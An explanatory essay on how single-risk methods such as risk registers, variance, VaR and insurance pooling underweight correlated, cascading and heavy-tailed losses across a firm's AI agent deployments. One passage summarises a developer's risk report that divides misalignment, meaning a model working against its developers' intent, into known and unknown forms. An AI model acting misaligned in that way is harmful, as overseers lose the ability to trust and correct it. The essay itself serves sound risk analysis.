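# Tail, compounding and cascading risks in AI deployment, and why portfolio methods underweight them

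## What distinguishes a tail risk, a compounding failure and a cascade?

Tail risks, compounding failures and cascades are three forms of loss that an organisation can underestimate when it assesses the risks of its AI systems one at a time. A tail risk is the risk of a very rare and very large loss. Compounding failures occur together, while in a cascade one failure causes others. People who work on AI risk have borrowed these ideas from statistics, climate science, disaster studies, power engineering and nuclear safety, sometimes changing their meanings.

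### A firm with 100 deployments

An imaginary wholesaler runs 100 AI deployments, or separate uses of AI in its business. Some answer customers' questions, while others read invoices, count stock, order goods or screen job applications. Most of them are AI agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a system that plans a series of steps towards a goal and carries them out with outside tools such as databases, email or payment software, with reduced human involvement. For example, an agent can pay a refund, rather than just draft a message about it as a chatbot would.

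The agent runs on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as "designed to be adaptable to a wide range of downstream tasks". Different companies may supply the agent and the model, so the wholesaler could buy ten agents from ten vendors and still depend on one model. Deployments that share a model, tools or infrastructure form a fleet.

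Suppose a firm has 100 AI deployments, each with a 1% probability of a serious failure in any year, and each failure costs $100,000. On average, the firm has one failure and loses $100,000 a year. That average is a poor guide to any particular year, so the firm also needs the loss distribution, which lists the possible losses over a period and the probability of each.

The 1% figure is not enough to write that list, because the list also depends on whether failures tend to coincide. Statisticians measure this with correlation, a number between −1 and 1. For two deployments that each either fail or do not, a correlation of 0 means the failures are independent, so one gives no information about the other, while a correlation of 1 means that both deployments fail or neither does. The table shows both cases for the whole firm.

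| Failures in the year | Loss | Probability if failures are independent | Probability if all deployments fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 36.6% | 99% |
| 1 | $100,000 | 37.0% | 0 |
| 2 | $200,000 | 18.5% | 0 |
| 3 or 4 | $300,000 to $400,000 | 7.6% | 0 |
| 5 to 99 | $500,000 to $9.9 million | 0.3% | 0 |
| 100 | $10 million | practically 0 | 1% |

The average loss is $100,000 in both cases. If failures are independent, the probability of ten or more in one year is below one in ten million. This is the effect of diversification, which makes total losses fairly predictable when many risks do not move together. If failures are perfectly correlated, the firm has no losses in 99 years out of a hundred and loses $10 million in the other one. Real fleets lie somewhere in between. A portfolio method describes risks one by one and then combines them, so it needs separate information about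 how likely they are to occur together.

### Definitions and a test

A tail risk is a possible single loss that is both large and improbable. The name comes from the graph of a loss distribution, which thins out into a long tail where such losses lie. Neither size nor rarity has a natural cut-off. A loss of $40 million might bankrupt a wholesaler but barely affect a large bank, so a sensible threshold depends on what the organisation can survive.

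Suppose the wholesaler's purchasing agent can sign contracts, and each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that it commits the firm to buying $40 million of goods the firm can't sell or return. The expected loss, probability times size, is $4,000 a year. A customer-service agent that wrongly issues a $50 voucher 200 times a year costs $10,000. A risk register that ranks by expected loss puts the vouchers first, although no plausible number of vouchers could close the firm.

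Compounding failures occur together, through a shared cause or by coincidence, without one triggering another. In a cascade, one failure causes others. The two can look alike from outside, since either can leave a firm with many broken systems in the same week. If preventing the first failure would also have prevented the second, they form a cascade; otherwise, they are compounding failures.

A compounding failure can occur when the supplier of a foundation model releases an overnight update that makes the model read 03/04 as 4 March instead of 3 April. By morning, the invoice agent is paying bills on the wrong dates, the scheduling agent is sending lorries out on the wrong days, and thirty deployments in all are malfunctioning. Fixing the invoice problem at once would not have helped the lorries, because the update caused both failures and neither triggered the other. Failures can also compound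 by coincidence, as when an expired security certificate takes the chatbot offline on the same day that a mistyped spreadsheet leads the recruitment tool to reject every applicant.

In a cascade, one error leads to further harm through other agents. For example, a stock-counting agent reports zero units of a part when the warehouse holds 10,000. The purchasing agent orders 10,000 more, the payments agent pays the supplier, and the cash-management agent draws on an expensive credit line to cover the payment. The later agents all worked as designed, so a correct count would have prevented the unnecessary order, payment and borrowing.

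Many real events would mix compounding failures with cascades. Suppose the date error also reaches the agent that tracks supplier contracts, and that agent marks 400 live contracts as expired. The purchasing agent, which reads no dates itself, stops ordering from those suppliers, and two days later the customer-service agent starts cancelling orders for goods that never arrived. If the contracts agent had escaped the error, the invoices and the lorries would still have gone wrong, so those failures compound with the contract failure. The halted purchases and the cancellations would not have happened, so they are part of a cascade that began with the contracts agent. The test has to be applied to pairs of failures because it gives no single answer for the whole event.

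If all this caused tens of millions of dollars in damage, and such events were rare enough, it would also be a tail loss. "Tail" describes the size and rarity of an outcome, whereas "compounding" and "cascade" describe how several failures coincide or become linked. A single contract can produce a tail loss without a second failure, and many cascades stop after one step that does little damage.

One difficulty with the counterfactual test is deciding what counts as a failure. If the faulty update counted as the first failure, the test would classify the case as a cascade, because none of the thirty deployments would have gone wrong had the supplier prevented it. The result depends on the units of analysis, so these must be chosen before the test is applied. Here the units are deployments, and a fault in something they depend on, such as a model, a cloud service or a shared tool, is treated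 as a cause. A regulator that oversees model suppliers could reasonably choose different units.

When chance is involved, whether one failure caused another is a matter of degree. Suppose the purchasing agent places a bad order in 1% of ordinary weeks and in 20% of the weeks that follow a false stock count. If false counts never prevent bad orders, then about one in twenty of the bad orders that follow a false count would have happened anyway, and the false count caused the other nineteen. The average number of further failures that one failure directly causes is the branching ratio, R, which measures whether cascades tend to die out or grow. A failure can also have backup causes. If two false reports reach the purchasing agent and either alone would have produced the bad order, removing one changes nothing. An investigator who tested them one at a time would clear both, so the test has to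 remove them together.

### Where the terms come from

Climate scientists have the most developed account of compounding. *A typology of compound weather and climate events* (Zscheischler, Martius and colleagues, 2020) defines compound events as "combinations of multiple climate drivers and/or hazards" that contribute to risk for society or the environment, and sorts them into four types. In a preconditioned event, an earlier state of the weather or climate makes a later hazard worse. In a multivariate event, several drivers or hazards jointly produce an impact. Temporally compounding events are successions of hazards, and spatially compounding events are hazards in several connected places whose effects add up. The types have "soft boundaries" because some events fit more than one.

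The standard example is heavy rain on saturated soil, which Zscheischler and colleagues use to show that a flood can be much worse than either the rain or the wet ground would have caused alone. The rain would have fallen even if the soil had been dry, so the hazards compound under the counterfactual test, yet the damage exceeds the sum of the separate damages. For the wholesaler, thirty AI failures on one morning may likewise do more damage than thirty spread over a year, if the same five engineers have to repair them all.

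Disaster studies uses both "compound" and "cascading". *What are Cascading Disasters?* (Alexander and Pescaroli, 2019) uses compound risk to cover both interacting extremes and events "merely coincident in time", such as an earthquake during a spell of intense cold. It describes cascading impacts as those that "disrupt critical infrastructure and closely linked organisational systems". Its main example is the earthquake that struck north-east Japan on 11 March 2011. The shaking killed about 100 people, the tsunami killed at least 19,360, and the release of radiation from the Fukushima plant left a clean-up that may take half a century. Car production stopped at factories in Europe. The disaster also counts as a cascade under the counterfactual test, because without the earthquake there would have been no tsunami, and without the tsunami no meltdown on that day.

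It agrees less well with the rest of Alexander and Pescaroli's vocabulary. They add "interacting" risks, in which one natural hazard sets off another, as when an earthquake causes landslides. They also add "interconnected" risks, in which a natural hazard sets off a technological accident, as when floods caused fires and explosions at industrial sites in Texas in 2017. Under the counterfactual test, these are all cascades. The finer classes are useful to a planner who must know which agency to call, but they matter less for estimating losses, where the main question is whether stopping one failure stops the next.

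The same two researchers wrote *Cross-Sectoral and Multi-Risk Approach to Cascading Disasters* (2017), guidance for UNISDR, the UN office for disaster risk reduction. It distinguishes compound disasters, which concern the "concurrent and combined nature of climate extremes", from cascades, in which the consequences of one crisis cause further ones. It also describes a rare event, the April 2010 eruption of the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull. The ash did little direct physical damage, but the closure of airspace stranded 8.5 million passengers and interrupted deliveries of medical supplies, including organs for transplant. The risk registers of affected countries such as the United Kingdom had no entry for volcanic ash. According to the guidance, even where registers exist, they tend to focus on the most likely impacts and neglect those with the most complex consequences.

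Power engineers use a narrower definition. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards for the continent's grid, defines cascading in its glossary as the "uncontrolled successive loss of system elements triggered by an incident at any location" (quoted in *Cascading Effect*, a collection of definitions from the German research organisation Fraunhofer). The word "uncontrolled" excludes cases where operators deliberately cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid. A German national definition in the same collection is closer to the counterfactual test, because it requires that "each individual event is the cause of the following event" and that the whole sequence goes back to one initial event.

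The causal part of these definitions is essential, because one failure following another is weak evidence that the first caused the second. If the faulty model update reaches the invoice agent on Monday and the payroll agent on Thursday, when payroll next runs, both failures have the same cause and differ only in timing, but the trouble will seem to have spread from one agent to the other.

The vocabulary for shared causes comes from nuclear engineering. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, defines common cause failures as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". Reactor designers rely on redundancy, installing several pumps or generators for one job so that it still gets done if any one of them fails. A bad batch of lubricant in every pump defeats that redundancy, even though no pump has damaged another. "Compounding" here mostly refers to failures with a shared cause like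 this. It also covers failures that coincide by chance, which the disaster literature includes but the nuclear definition does not.

### How AI researchers use the words

Some recent work on AI treats the two mechanisms separately. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe systems in which a lead agent divides a research task among several others, and warn that errors can "propagate between agents". They distinguish this from "correlated failures", which arise when several agents run on the same base model or use the same tools. They add that evidence of such failures in deployed systems was still limited in February 2026. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, likewise distinguishes "cascading reliability failures", in which the network of agents passes on and reinforces errors, from "monoculture collapse", in which agents with similar underlying models are vulnerable to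 the same inputs.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) uses the heading "cascading effects" for both cascades and shared causes. Its example from outside AI is clearly a cascade, since power cuts cause internet outages, which cause further power cuts. Its other example is a minor defect in a foundation model that appears in every product built on it. By the counterfactual test, that defect is a shared cause, because no product has harmed another and repairing one does not protect the next. The paper's usage on tail risks fits the one here, since it treats them as rare catastrophic losses that interconnection, feedback and cascades can lead to.

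*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the opposite mistake. It uses "correlated failures" to describe a false statement by one agent becoming an accepted premise for the agents downstream. These failures are correlated in the statistical sense, because they occur together more often than they would by chance, but a shared cause can produce the same correlation. A correlation of 0.3 between two agents' errors could come from a common model, from one agent passing its errors to the other, or from both.

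*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) defines cascading failures as those that spread one agent's error and amplify the harm beyond what any single agent could cause. This describes the cascades people worry about, but it would exclude a false stock count that leads to one mistaken order and goes no further. It is better to measure whether a cascade grows than to make growth part of the definition.

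"Compounding" causes more confusion than either of the other terms, because in discussions of AI agents it often means that errors accumulate along a chain of steps. The calculation is short. If an agent gets each step right with probability 99%, independently of the other steps, and a task has 100 steps that must all be right, the probability of success is

0.99 × 0.99 × … × 0.99 (100 times) = 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

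So an agent that is 99% reliable per step finishes about 37% of such tasks. At 99.9% per step it finishes about 90%, and to finish 99% it needs roughly 99.99%. These figures assume that no errors are corrected. If the 99% agent catches and corrects half its mistakes, its effective reliability rises to 99.5% per step and it finishes about 61% of the tasks. Correction rates in practice have to be measured, and they can be low. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study by Barrak of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

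The 37% equals the wholesaler's chance of a year without failures, since both are 0.99 raised to the 100th power. But when one of 100 independent deployments fails, the firm loses $100,000 and the other 99 keep running, whereas a failure in any of 100 dependent steps makes the whole task fail.

"Compounding" can also mean that a risk worsens over time, a sense that comes from compound interest. Kolt and colleagues use it this way when they warn that errors in one generation of models could enter the training data of the next and "compound with each successive generation".

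Below, "compounding failures" always means several failures that occur together without one triggering another, rather than either of these meanings. An agent that ruins its task by going wrong at step 12 counts as one failure of one deployment, however many later steps the error affects. Errors that pass from one model generation to the next count as a slow cascade.

### Why the distinction matters for action

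Different mechanisms need different remedies, and money spent on the wrong one can be entirely wasted. The wholesaler can hold reserves or buy insurance against a tail risk in a single deployment if the worst loss has a limit that it can afford to cover. Otherwise it has to prevent or cap the loss. A rule in the payment software that blocks any contract above $1 million would reduce the $40 million disaster to a loss the wholesaler could absorb, and the wholesaler wouldn't need to know whether the original probability was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000.

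The remedy for shared causes of failure is variety. The firm could run its deployments on two or three foundation models, or let an update reach ten deployments a week before it reaches the other ninety. This adds expense because, as Kolt and colleagues point out, applications are cheap when many of them reuse one expensive model. Variety also helps only to the extent that the models actually differ, and two models with different names may have learned the same mistakes from similar data.

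Cascades should be managed with barriers, such as a check on the stock count before the purchasing agent acts on it, a limit on automatic orders, and a person who must approve any unusual payment. UNISDR likewise says that national planners need to know how to stop cascades from escalating as well as how to assess them. The check on the stock count would have prevented the surplus order, the payment and the loan, but not the date error, which reached thirty deployments directly from the model. Using a second foundation model in the purchasing agent would not have prevented the surplus order, because any competent model that received a stock count of zero would have ordered more parts.

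## How do standard portfolio methods add up risks, and when do they work?

To decide how much to spend on reserves, variety or barriers, the wholesaler needs an estimate of its total risk. It could keep a risk register, calculate the mean and variance of its losses, pool its losses through an insurer, or calculate its value at risk. All these methods start from descriptions of individual risks, but they need different amounts of information about how those risks move together.

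### Risk registers

Companies, safety engineers and national governments keep risk registers, which list each danger with its probability and severity. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss from that danger, and adding the results gives the organisation's total expected loss. For the wholesaler, $10,000 a year for vouchers and $4,000 for the purchasing disaster add up to $14,000.

Adding up the risks gives the correct average loss, however closely they are related. So the firm with 100 deployments lost $100,000 a year on average whether its failures were independent or simultaneous. But the probability on each line has to include failures that start elsewhere. If someone scores the purchasing agent assuming that stock counts are always right, the register omits the bad orders that false counts cause, and even the average is too low.

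Many risk registers use scores instead of dollars and percentages. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn that such scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. Scores can also misrank risks. Suppose a register uses five-point scales on which each step is a tenfold increase, with probabilities from 0.01% to 100% and losses from $1,000 to $10 million. A risk that scores 1 for probability and 5 for severity has an expected loss of $1,000, and so does a risk that scores 3 on both. But multiplying the scores gives 5 for the first risk and 9 for the second, so the rare catastrophe ranks lower.

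### How AI developers score risks

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks that explain how they intend to manage catastrophic risks. According to Ziosi and colleagues, these frameworks tend to determine whether each risk is acceptable on its own, but rules for combining risks are "often absent or left implicit". For example, it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable.

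*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed twelve of these documents and found even less arithmetic than in a risk register. Nine of the twelve companies monitored two to four kinds of risk, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. None published probability or severity scores for its risk models, and none stated the risk it would tolerate as a product of the two. NVIDIA came closest by defining risk as likelihood times severity times observability, but the formula did not seem to be connected to any risk scenarios.

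Two developers' documents show the same separation. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI estimates severity and probability for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control over a model. It then reviews each category's risk tier before accepting the remaining risk. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to analyze each threat and then assess overall risk, but the policy does not prescribe how to derive the overall assessment from the individual analyses.

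Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 came closer to adding up risks, at least for misalignment, which roughly means a model working against what its developers intended. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the company divided this risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations, and unknown misalignment confined to particular contexts. For each, it considered the probability, the expected harm and the share of harm that safeguards would fail to stop. Mowshowitz accepts this as an "accounting identity" but doubts that anyone can measure the terms.

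Developers score dangers separately, but most don't add up the scores, so the total risk can exceed a limit that each risk meets on its own. For example, if four independent risks each have a 0.9% yearly chance of causing a disaster, each is under a 1% limit, but the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 3.6%.

Some schemes for rating a company's own agents combine scores. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) scores each agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions and averages the scores. An agent with eleven 1s and one 3 averages 1.17, which looks almost harmless, so ARC also stores the highest score for use in the final rating. That rating covers only one agent, so a firm with 100 agents would have 100 ratings and no figure for their combined risk.

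### Mean, variance and diversification

Variance, the usual measure of how widely losses spread, is their average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to interpret because it is in dollars.

In *Portfolio Selection*, Markowitz (1952) proposed that investors weigh expected return against variance. He rejected the rule that they should maximise expected return alone, because it would have them put all their money into the security with the highest expected return. He also showed that a portfolio's variance depends on the covariance of every pair of securities in it, which is the correlation between the two multiplied by both standard deviations. Analysing a portfolio of 100 securities therefore requires 100 expected returns, 100 variances and 4,950 correlations.

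Markowitz argued that holding many securities was not enough to diversify a portfolio well. He wrote that sixty railway shares are less well diversified than a portfolio of the same size spread over railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing, because firms in the same industry are more likely to do badly together. "Diversification cannot eliminate all variance," he wrote. Portfolio managers now routinely use techniques that grew out of this work, according to Henderson, the editor of *The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics*. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, says trillions of dollars are invested using Markowitz's methods.

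The limit to diversification follows from his sum in a few steps. Take N risks, each with standard deviation s, and let every pair have correlation r. The variance of the total contains N variances of s² and N(N − 1) covariances of rs²:

variance of the total = Ns² + N(N − 1)rs².

The average loss per risk is the total divided by N, so its variance is the total's variance divided by N²:

variance of the average = s²(1/N + (1 − 1/N)r).

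As N grows, 1/N shrinks towards zero and the variance falls towards s²r, but never below it. The table gives the standard deviation of the average as a percentage of s.

| Number of risks | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 32% | 33% | 44% | 61% |
| 100 | 10% | 14% | 33% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 10% | 32% | 55% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 10% | 32% | 55% |

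If the correlation between risks is 0.1, diversifying across any number of them gives no more protection than diversifying across ten independent ones. Most of the benefit comes from the first risks added, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds almost no protection.

### Value at risk for 100 independent deployments

Suppose a much larger firm has the same 100 deployments and the same independent 1% yearly chances of failure as the wholesaler, but each failure costs $10 million. The expected loss is 100 × 1% × $10 million, or $10 million a year. The standard deviation for one deployment is $10 million × √(0.01 × 0.99), or $994,987. Because the failures are independent, the variances add, and the standard deviation of the total is √100 = 10 times as large, about $9.9 million. That is about as large as the expected loss, so a firm that budgets $10 million a year will often be badly wrong.

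Value at risk (VaR) is the level that losses will stay at or below with a stated probability, such as 99%. To find it, an analyst lists the possible losses from smallest to largest and adds up their probabilities until the total reaches the chosen probability. Banks use VaR to monitor possible trading losses, and EU rules set insurers' capital requirements at a 99.5% VaR over one year.

| Failures in the year | Loss | Probability | Running total |
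|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| 1 | $10 million | 37.0% | 73.6% |
| 2 | $20 million | 18.5% | 92.1% |
| 3 | $30 million | 6.1% | 98.2% |
| 4 | $40 million | 1.5% | 99.7% |
| 5 or more | $50 million or more | 0.3% | 100% |

The running total passes 99% at four failures, so the 99% VaR is $40 million. Five or more failures occur in about 0.3% of years.

An analyst who knew only the mean and standard deviation might assume a bell curve and add 2.33 standard deviations to the mean, which gives $33 million. Under a bell curve, the chance of losing more than that would be 1%, but the true chance is 1.8%. The shortcut is rough but usable when losses are independent and each has a fixed size.

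Unlike expected losses, VaR figures cannot be added line by line. Each deployment has a 99% chance of losing nothing, so its 99% VaR is zero. The VaRs of the hundred deployments therefore add up to zero, but the fleet's VaR is $40 million. The firm has to build the joint loss distribution first and read the fleet's VaR from that. VaR also doesn't measure how bad the remaining 1% of years could be, which a related measure, expected shortfall, is designed to do.

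### Insurance pooling

A firm that cannot absorb $40 million of losses in a year can pay an insurer to pool its losses with those of other firms. If an insurer covers 100 such firms, and all 10,000 deployments fail independently, its expected payout is $1 billion a year with a standard deviation of about $99 million. That is about 10% of the mean, compared with 100% for a single firm. The standard deviation is about ten times a single firm's in dollars, but total premiums are 100 times as large, so the insurer can charge each firm a little over its expected $10 million loss and keep enough capital for a bad year. The underlying result is the law of large numbers.

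Pooling works only for some risks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists six conditions, condensed from a longer list that Berliner published in 1982. Losses should happen by chance, and insurers should be able to estimate their probability and severity. Losses should also be independent of each other, so that the law of large numbers applies, and have a maximum size. The premium should be acceptable to both insurer and customer. Customers should not cause losses on purpose or grow careless because they are insured.

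### When the methods are sound

Portfolio methods depend on the same statistical conditions as insurance. Analysts first need enough data to estimate the probabilities. A firm that runs 100 deployments for a year without a failure might conclude that 1% is a cautious estimate of each deployment's annual chance of failure. But if the true chance were 3%, the firm would have about a 5% chance of seeing no failures that year. At 3%, the expected loss is $30 million and the 99% VaR is $80 million, twice the VaR at 1%.

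The variance must also be finite and stable. Any loss with a firm upper limit has finite variance, but some heavy-tailed distributions have infinite variance, and estimates from past data then jump whenever a new extreme arrives. Markowitz treated probabilities as fixed for simplicity and acknowledged that a general treatment would let them change over time. An update to a foundation model can suddenly change the failure rates of the deployments built on it.

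Dependence between the losses has to be weak, and the more losses there are, the weaker it has to be. By the formula above, correlation multiplies the variance of the total by 1 + (N − 1)r. In a fleet of 100, a correlation of 0.01, too small to notice by watching two deployments, almost doubles the variance and raises the standard deviation from $9.9 million to $14 million.

The methods also assume that one loss does not change the probability or size of another. This assumption does not hold when a false stock count leads to a bad order, or when simultaneous failures need the same few engineers.

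Life insurance comes close to meeting these conditions in ordinary years. Insurers can draw on records of millions of deaths, contracts fix the payout in advance, and one customer's death rarely causes another's. The United States recorded about 2.81 million deaths in 2017, 2.84 million in 2018 and 2.85 million in 2019, a change of about 1% or less each year. These figures include people without insurance, but they show how steady the underlying risk can be.

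In 2020 deaths rose to 3.38 million, about 19% more than the year before, mainly because of covid-19. If deaths were independent, chance would typically move the annual count by about 1,700, or less than 0.1%. Assuming independence had worked well enough for pricing policies, but insurers could not have used it to anticipate a year in which one cause affected people everywhere.

Portfolio methods remain useful even where the conditions hold only roughly. A small firm can build a register in a spreadsheet, and anyone who doubts the total can check each line. Firms can also check estimates against outcomes. A bank that calculates a 99% VaR for each of about 250 trading days a year should see losses above it on two or three days, and ten such days would show that something is wrong. A yearly 99% VaR for AI failures is much harder to check, because losses would exceed a correct one only about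 once a century.

Variants of these methods relax each condition. When data are scarce, analysts can use expert estimates and carry the uncertainty through to the total. *CORTEX* (2025), a scoring scheme for AI vulnerabilities, does this with Bayesian aggregation and Monte Carlo simulation, which generates many random outcomes to build a distribution. Analysts can also replace the bell curve with a heavier-tailed distribution, and include correlations by modeling the joint distribution. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) has assessors trace how one risk could transmit or amplify others, then report the highest risk level so that averaging does not dilute it. However, reporting the maximum gives a hundred medium risks the same rating as one.

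The variants need information that separate scores do not contain, and collecting it is worthwhile only if the simpler methods would be seriously wrong. For AI deployments, that depends on whether losses have a finite and stable variance, whether failures are only weakly dependent, and whether one failure leaves the probability and size of the others unchanged.

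## Why do these methods miss rare, extreme losses?

Portfolio methods can understate extreme losses even when all failures are independent. An analyst may assume a loss distribution whose tail is too thin, have too few observations to notice the mistake, and report value at risk (VaR), which does not depend on the size of the worst losses.

### Thin and heavy tails

In the examples so far, every failure of a deployment cost the same amount. In practice, one agent might issue a wrong voucher and another might sign a $40 million contract, so an analyst also has to assume a shape for the distribution of losses. A common first choice is the normal distribution, or bell curve, which has a thin tail. Each equal step away from the mean makes losses rarer by a larger factor than the step before.

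In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme losses become rarer only slowly as they grow. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the probability of a loss above x is

P(L > x) = (m/x)^a

where m is the smallest possible loss. The exponent a determines how quickly large losses become rare, and a lower a means a heavier tail. Doubling x always divides the probability by 2^a, whether the step is from $2 million to $4 million or from $2 billion to $4 billion. At a = 1.5, that factor is about 2.8.

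Suppose a firm knows only that its losses exceed $33 million in one year out of a hundred. That figure fits the bell curve used earlier to approximate 100 deployments, with a mean of $10 million and a standard deviation of $9.9 million. It also fits a Pareto distribution with a = 1.5 and m = $1.53 million.

| Loss in a year | Probability under the bell curve | Probability under the Pareto distribution |
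|---|---|---|
| Over $33 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Over $66 million | about 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 280 |
| Over $132 million | practically 0 | 1 in 800 |
| Over $330 million | practically 0 | about 1 in 3,200 |

The Pareto distribution has the lower average loss, $4.6 million a year against $10 million, so it would rank as the safer of the two in a register sorted by expected loss.

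Under a Pareto distribution with shape parameter a, the worst fraction p of events accounts for p^(1 − 1/a) of the expected total loss. At a = 1.5, the worst 1% of events account for about 22% of the total. At a = 1.16, which matches the popular rule that 20% of causes produce 80% of effects, they account for about 53%. For a bell curve whose standard deviation is a third of its mean, they account for only about 2%. An analyst who discards the worst 1% of losses as outliers therefore leaves out more than half of the expected loss when a = 1.16.

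Heavy tails also weaken diversification. If the tail exponent a is 2 or less, the variance is infinite and Markowitz's formula no longer applies. If a is 1 or less, the mean is infinite too. When a is between 1 and 2, averages converge, but slowly. At a = 1.5, halving the typical error takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for thin tails, and pooling 100 independent risks narrows the relative spread of losses by a factor of about five instead of ten.

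Economists often call heavy tails "fat", but they define the term differently. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, calls a tail fat if its probabilities fall more slowly than exponentially. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, notes that there is no generally accepted definition and describes a narrower one that covers only tails that decline like those of a Pareto distribution.

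The best-known evidence against thin tails comes from financial markets. On 19 October 1987, US share prices fell by 23%. If daily price changes followed a bell curve with a typical standard deviation of 1%, the chance of such a fall on any given day would be less than 1 in 10^116. Nordhaus treats that crash as a warning to risk analysts, along with the market turmoil of 2008 and of 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed.

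AI has no comparable record. In *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) points to a shortage of data on AI's effects that analysts could use to fit any distribution, whether thin-tailed or heavy-tailed.

### Too few observations

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use, independently of other uses. The probability of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So a developer who sees no failures in n tests can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

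Suppose a developer tests an agent a million times without a serious failure. The true failure rate could still be as high as three in a million, which would produce 30,000 serious failures if customers then used the agent ten billion times. The true number might also be zero, and the developer cannot tell from the tests which is closer to the truth. To show that they should expect at most one serious failure in ten billion uses, the developer would need 30 billion tests without a failure.

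The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the million tests are variations on 1,000 prompts, and all the variations on a prompt pass or fail together, the developer has only 1,000 independent tests. The upper limit is then three in a thousand, or 30 million failures in ten billion uses. Attackers can cause even more failures, because they look for inputs that fail instead of sampling at random.

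Records of past losses have the same weakness. A firm with 20 years of records has about an 82% chance of never having seen a once-a-century loss. Some researchers try to make up for the missing data by extrapolating from a model's moderately bad outputs to its worst ones, but they have to assume that the tail keeps the same shape.

### What value at risk leaves out

The bell curve and the Pareto distribution in the table have the same 99% VaR, $33 million, but only the Pareto distribution makes a $330 million loss a realistic possibility. The wholesaler's purchasing agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a $40 million mistake, yet its 99% VaR is zero, and it would still be zero if the mistake cost $40 billion. A manager who has to keep VaR under a limit can do so by choosing risks with enormous losses that are just rare enough to fall beyond the threshold.

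Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss across a set share of cases, the worst ones, so the 99% ES is the average loss in the worst 1%. For the purchasing agent, 1 in 100 of those worst cases costs $40 million and the rest cost nothing, so the 99% ES is $400,000. If the mistake cost $40 billion instead, the 99% ES would be $400 million. For the two distributions in the table, the 99% ES is about $37 million under the bell curve and $99 million under the Pareto.

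VaR can also make diversification appear to increase risk. Suppose two independent loans each have a 4% chance of losing 100. Each loan has a 96% chance of losing nothing, so its 95% VaR is 0. Together, they have only a 92.16% chance (0.96 × 0.96) of losing nothing and a 99.84% chance of losing 100 or less, so the pair's 95% VaR is 100.

To find the ES of one loan, average over the worst 5% of cases. The loan loses 100 in four-fifths of them and nothing in the rest, which gives 80. For the pair, both loans fail in 0.16% of cases, and the other 4.84% of the worst cases each cost 100:

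(0.16 × 200 + 4.84 × 100) / 5 ≈ 103.

| | 95% VaR | 95% ES |
|---|---|---|
| One loan of 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Sum of the figures for two loans | 0 | 160 |
| Two loans of 100 held together | 100 | 103 |
| One loan of 200 | 0 | 160 |

A bank with 200 to lend would report a VaR of 0 if it lent everything to one borrower and 100 if it split the money between two. ES correctly ranks splitting the money as less risky. This problem with VaR can arise for rare, all-or-nothing losses, but not for losses that follow a bell curve. AI deployments can fail in this all-or-nothing way, as in the earlier example where 100 separate VaRs were zero but the fleet's VaR was $40 million.

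*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties that a risk measure should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. If one portfolio loses at least as much as another in every outcome, its risk should be at least as high. Doubling every holding should double the risk. Adding a certain loss of $1 million should raise the risk by $1 million. The risk of two portfolios together should be no greater than the sum of their separate risks, a property called subadditivity. VaR fails only subadditivity, and ES satisfies all four.

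Artzner and colleagues also showed that coherent measures can be built from scenarios. Here a scenario is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes, and the measure is the highest expected loss across a list of scenarios. For 95% ES, the list includes every scenario in which no outcome is more than 20 times as likely as the firm estimated. For a single loan, the worst scenario raises the chance of default from 4% to 80%, which makes the expected loss 80, as before. A firm's 95% ES is therefore also its highest expected loss if it has underestimated the probabilities of some outcomes by up to a factor of 20.

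Subadditivity has critics. *Can a coherent risk measure be too subadditive?* (2008) shows that if regulators let two insurers hold less capital after a merger, the risk that losses exceed capital can increase. The paper proposes keeping subadditivity but adding a condition to limit this effect.

### What practitioners changed

The Basel Committee sets international standards for bank regulation. Its revised framework for market risk, the risk of losses from changes in market prices, replaced VaR with an expected shortfall measured under stress, to help ensure "prudent capture of 'tail risk'" (Basel Committee, 2016). The framework also replaced the assumption that a bank could get out of any position in ten days with different periods for different assets. The final standard, *Minimum capital requirements for market risk*, kept expected shortfall for banks that use their own models.

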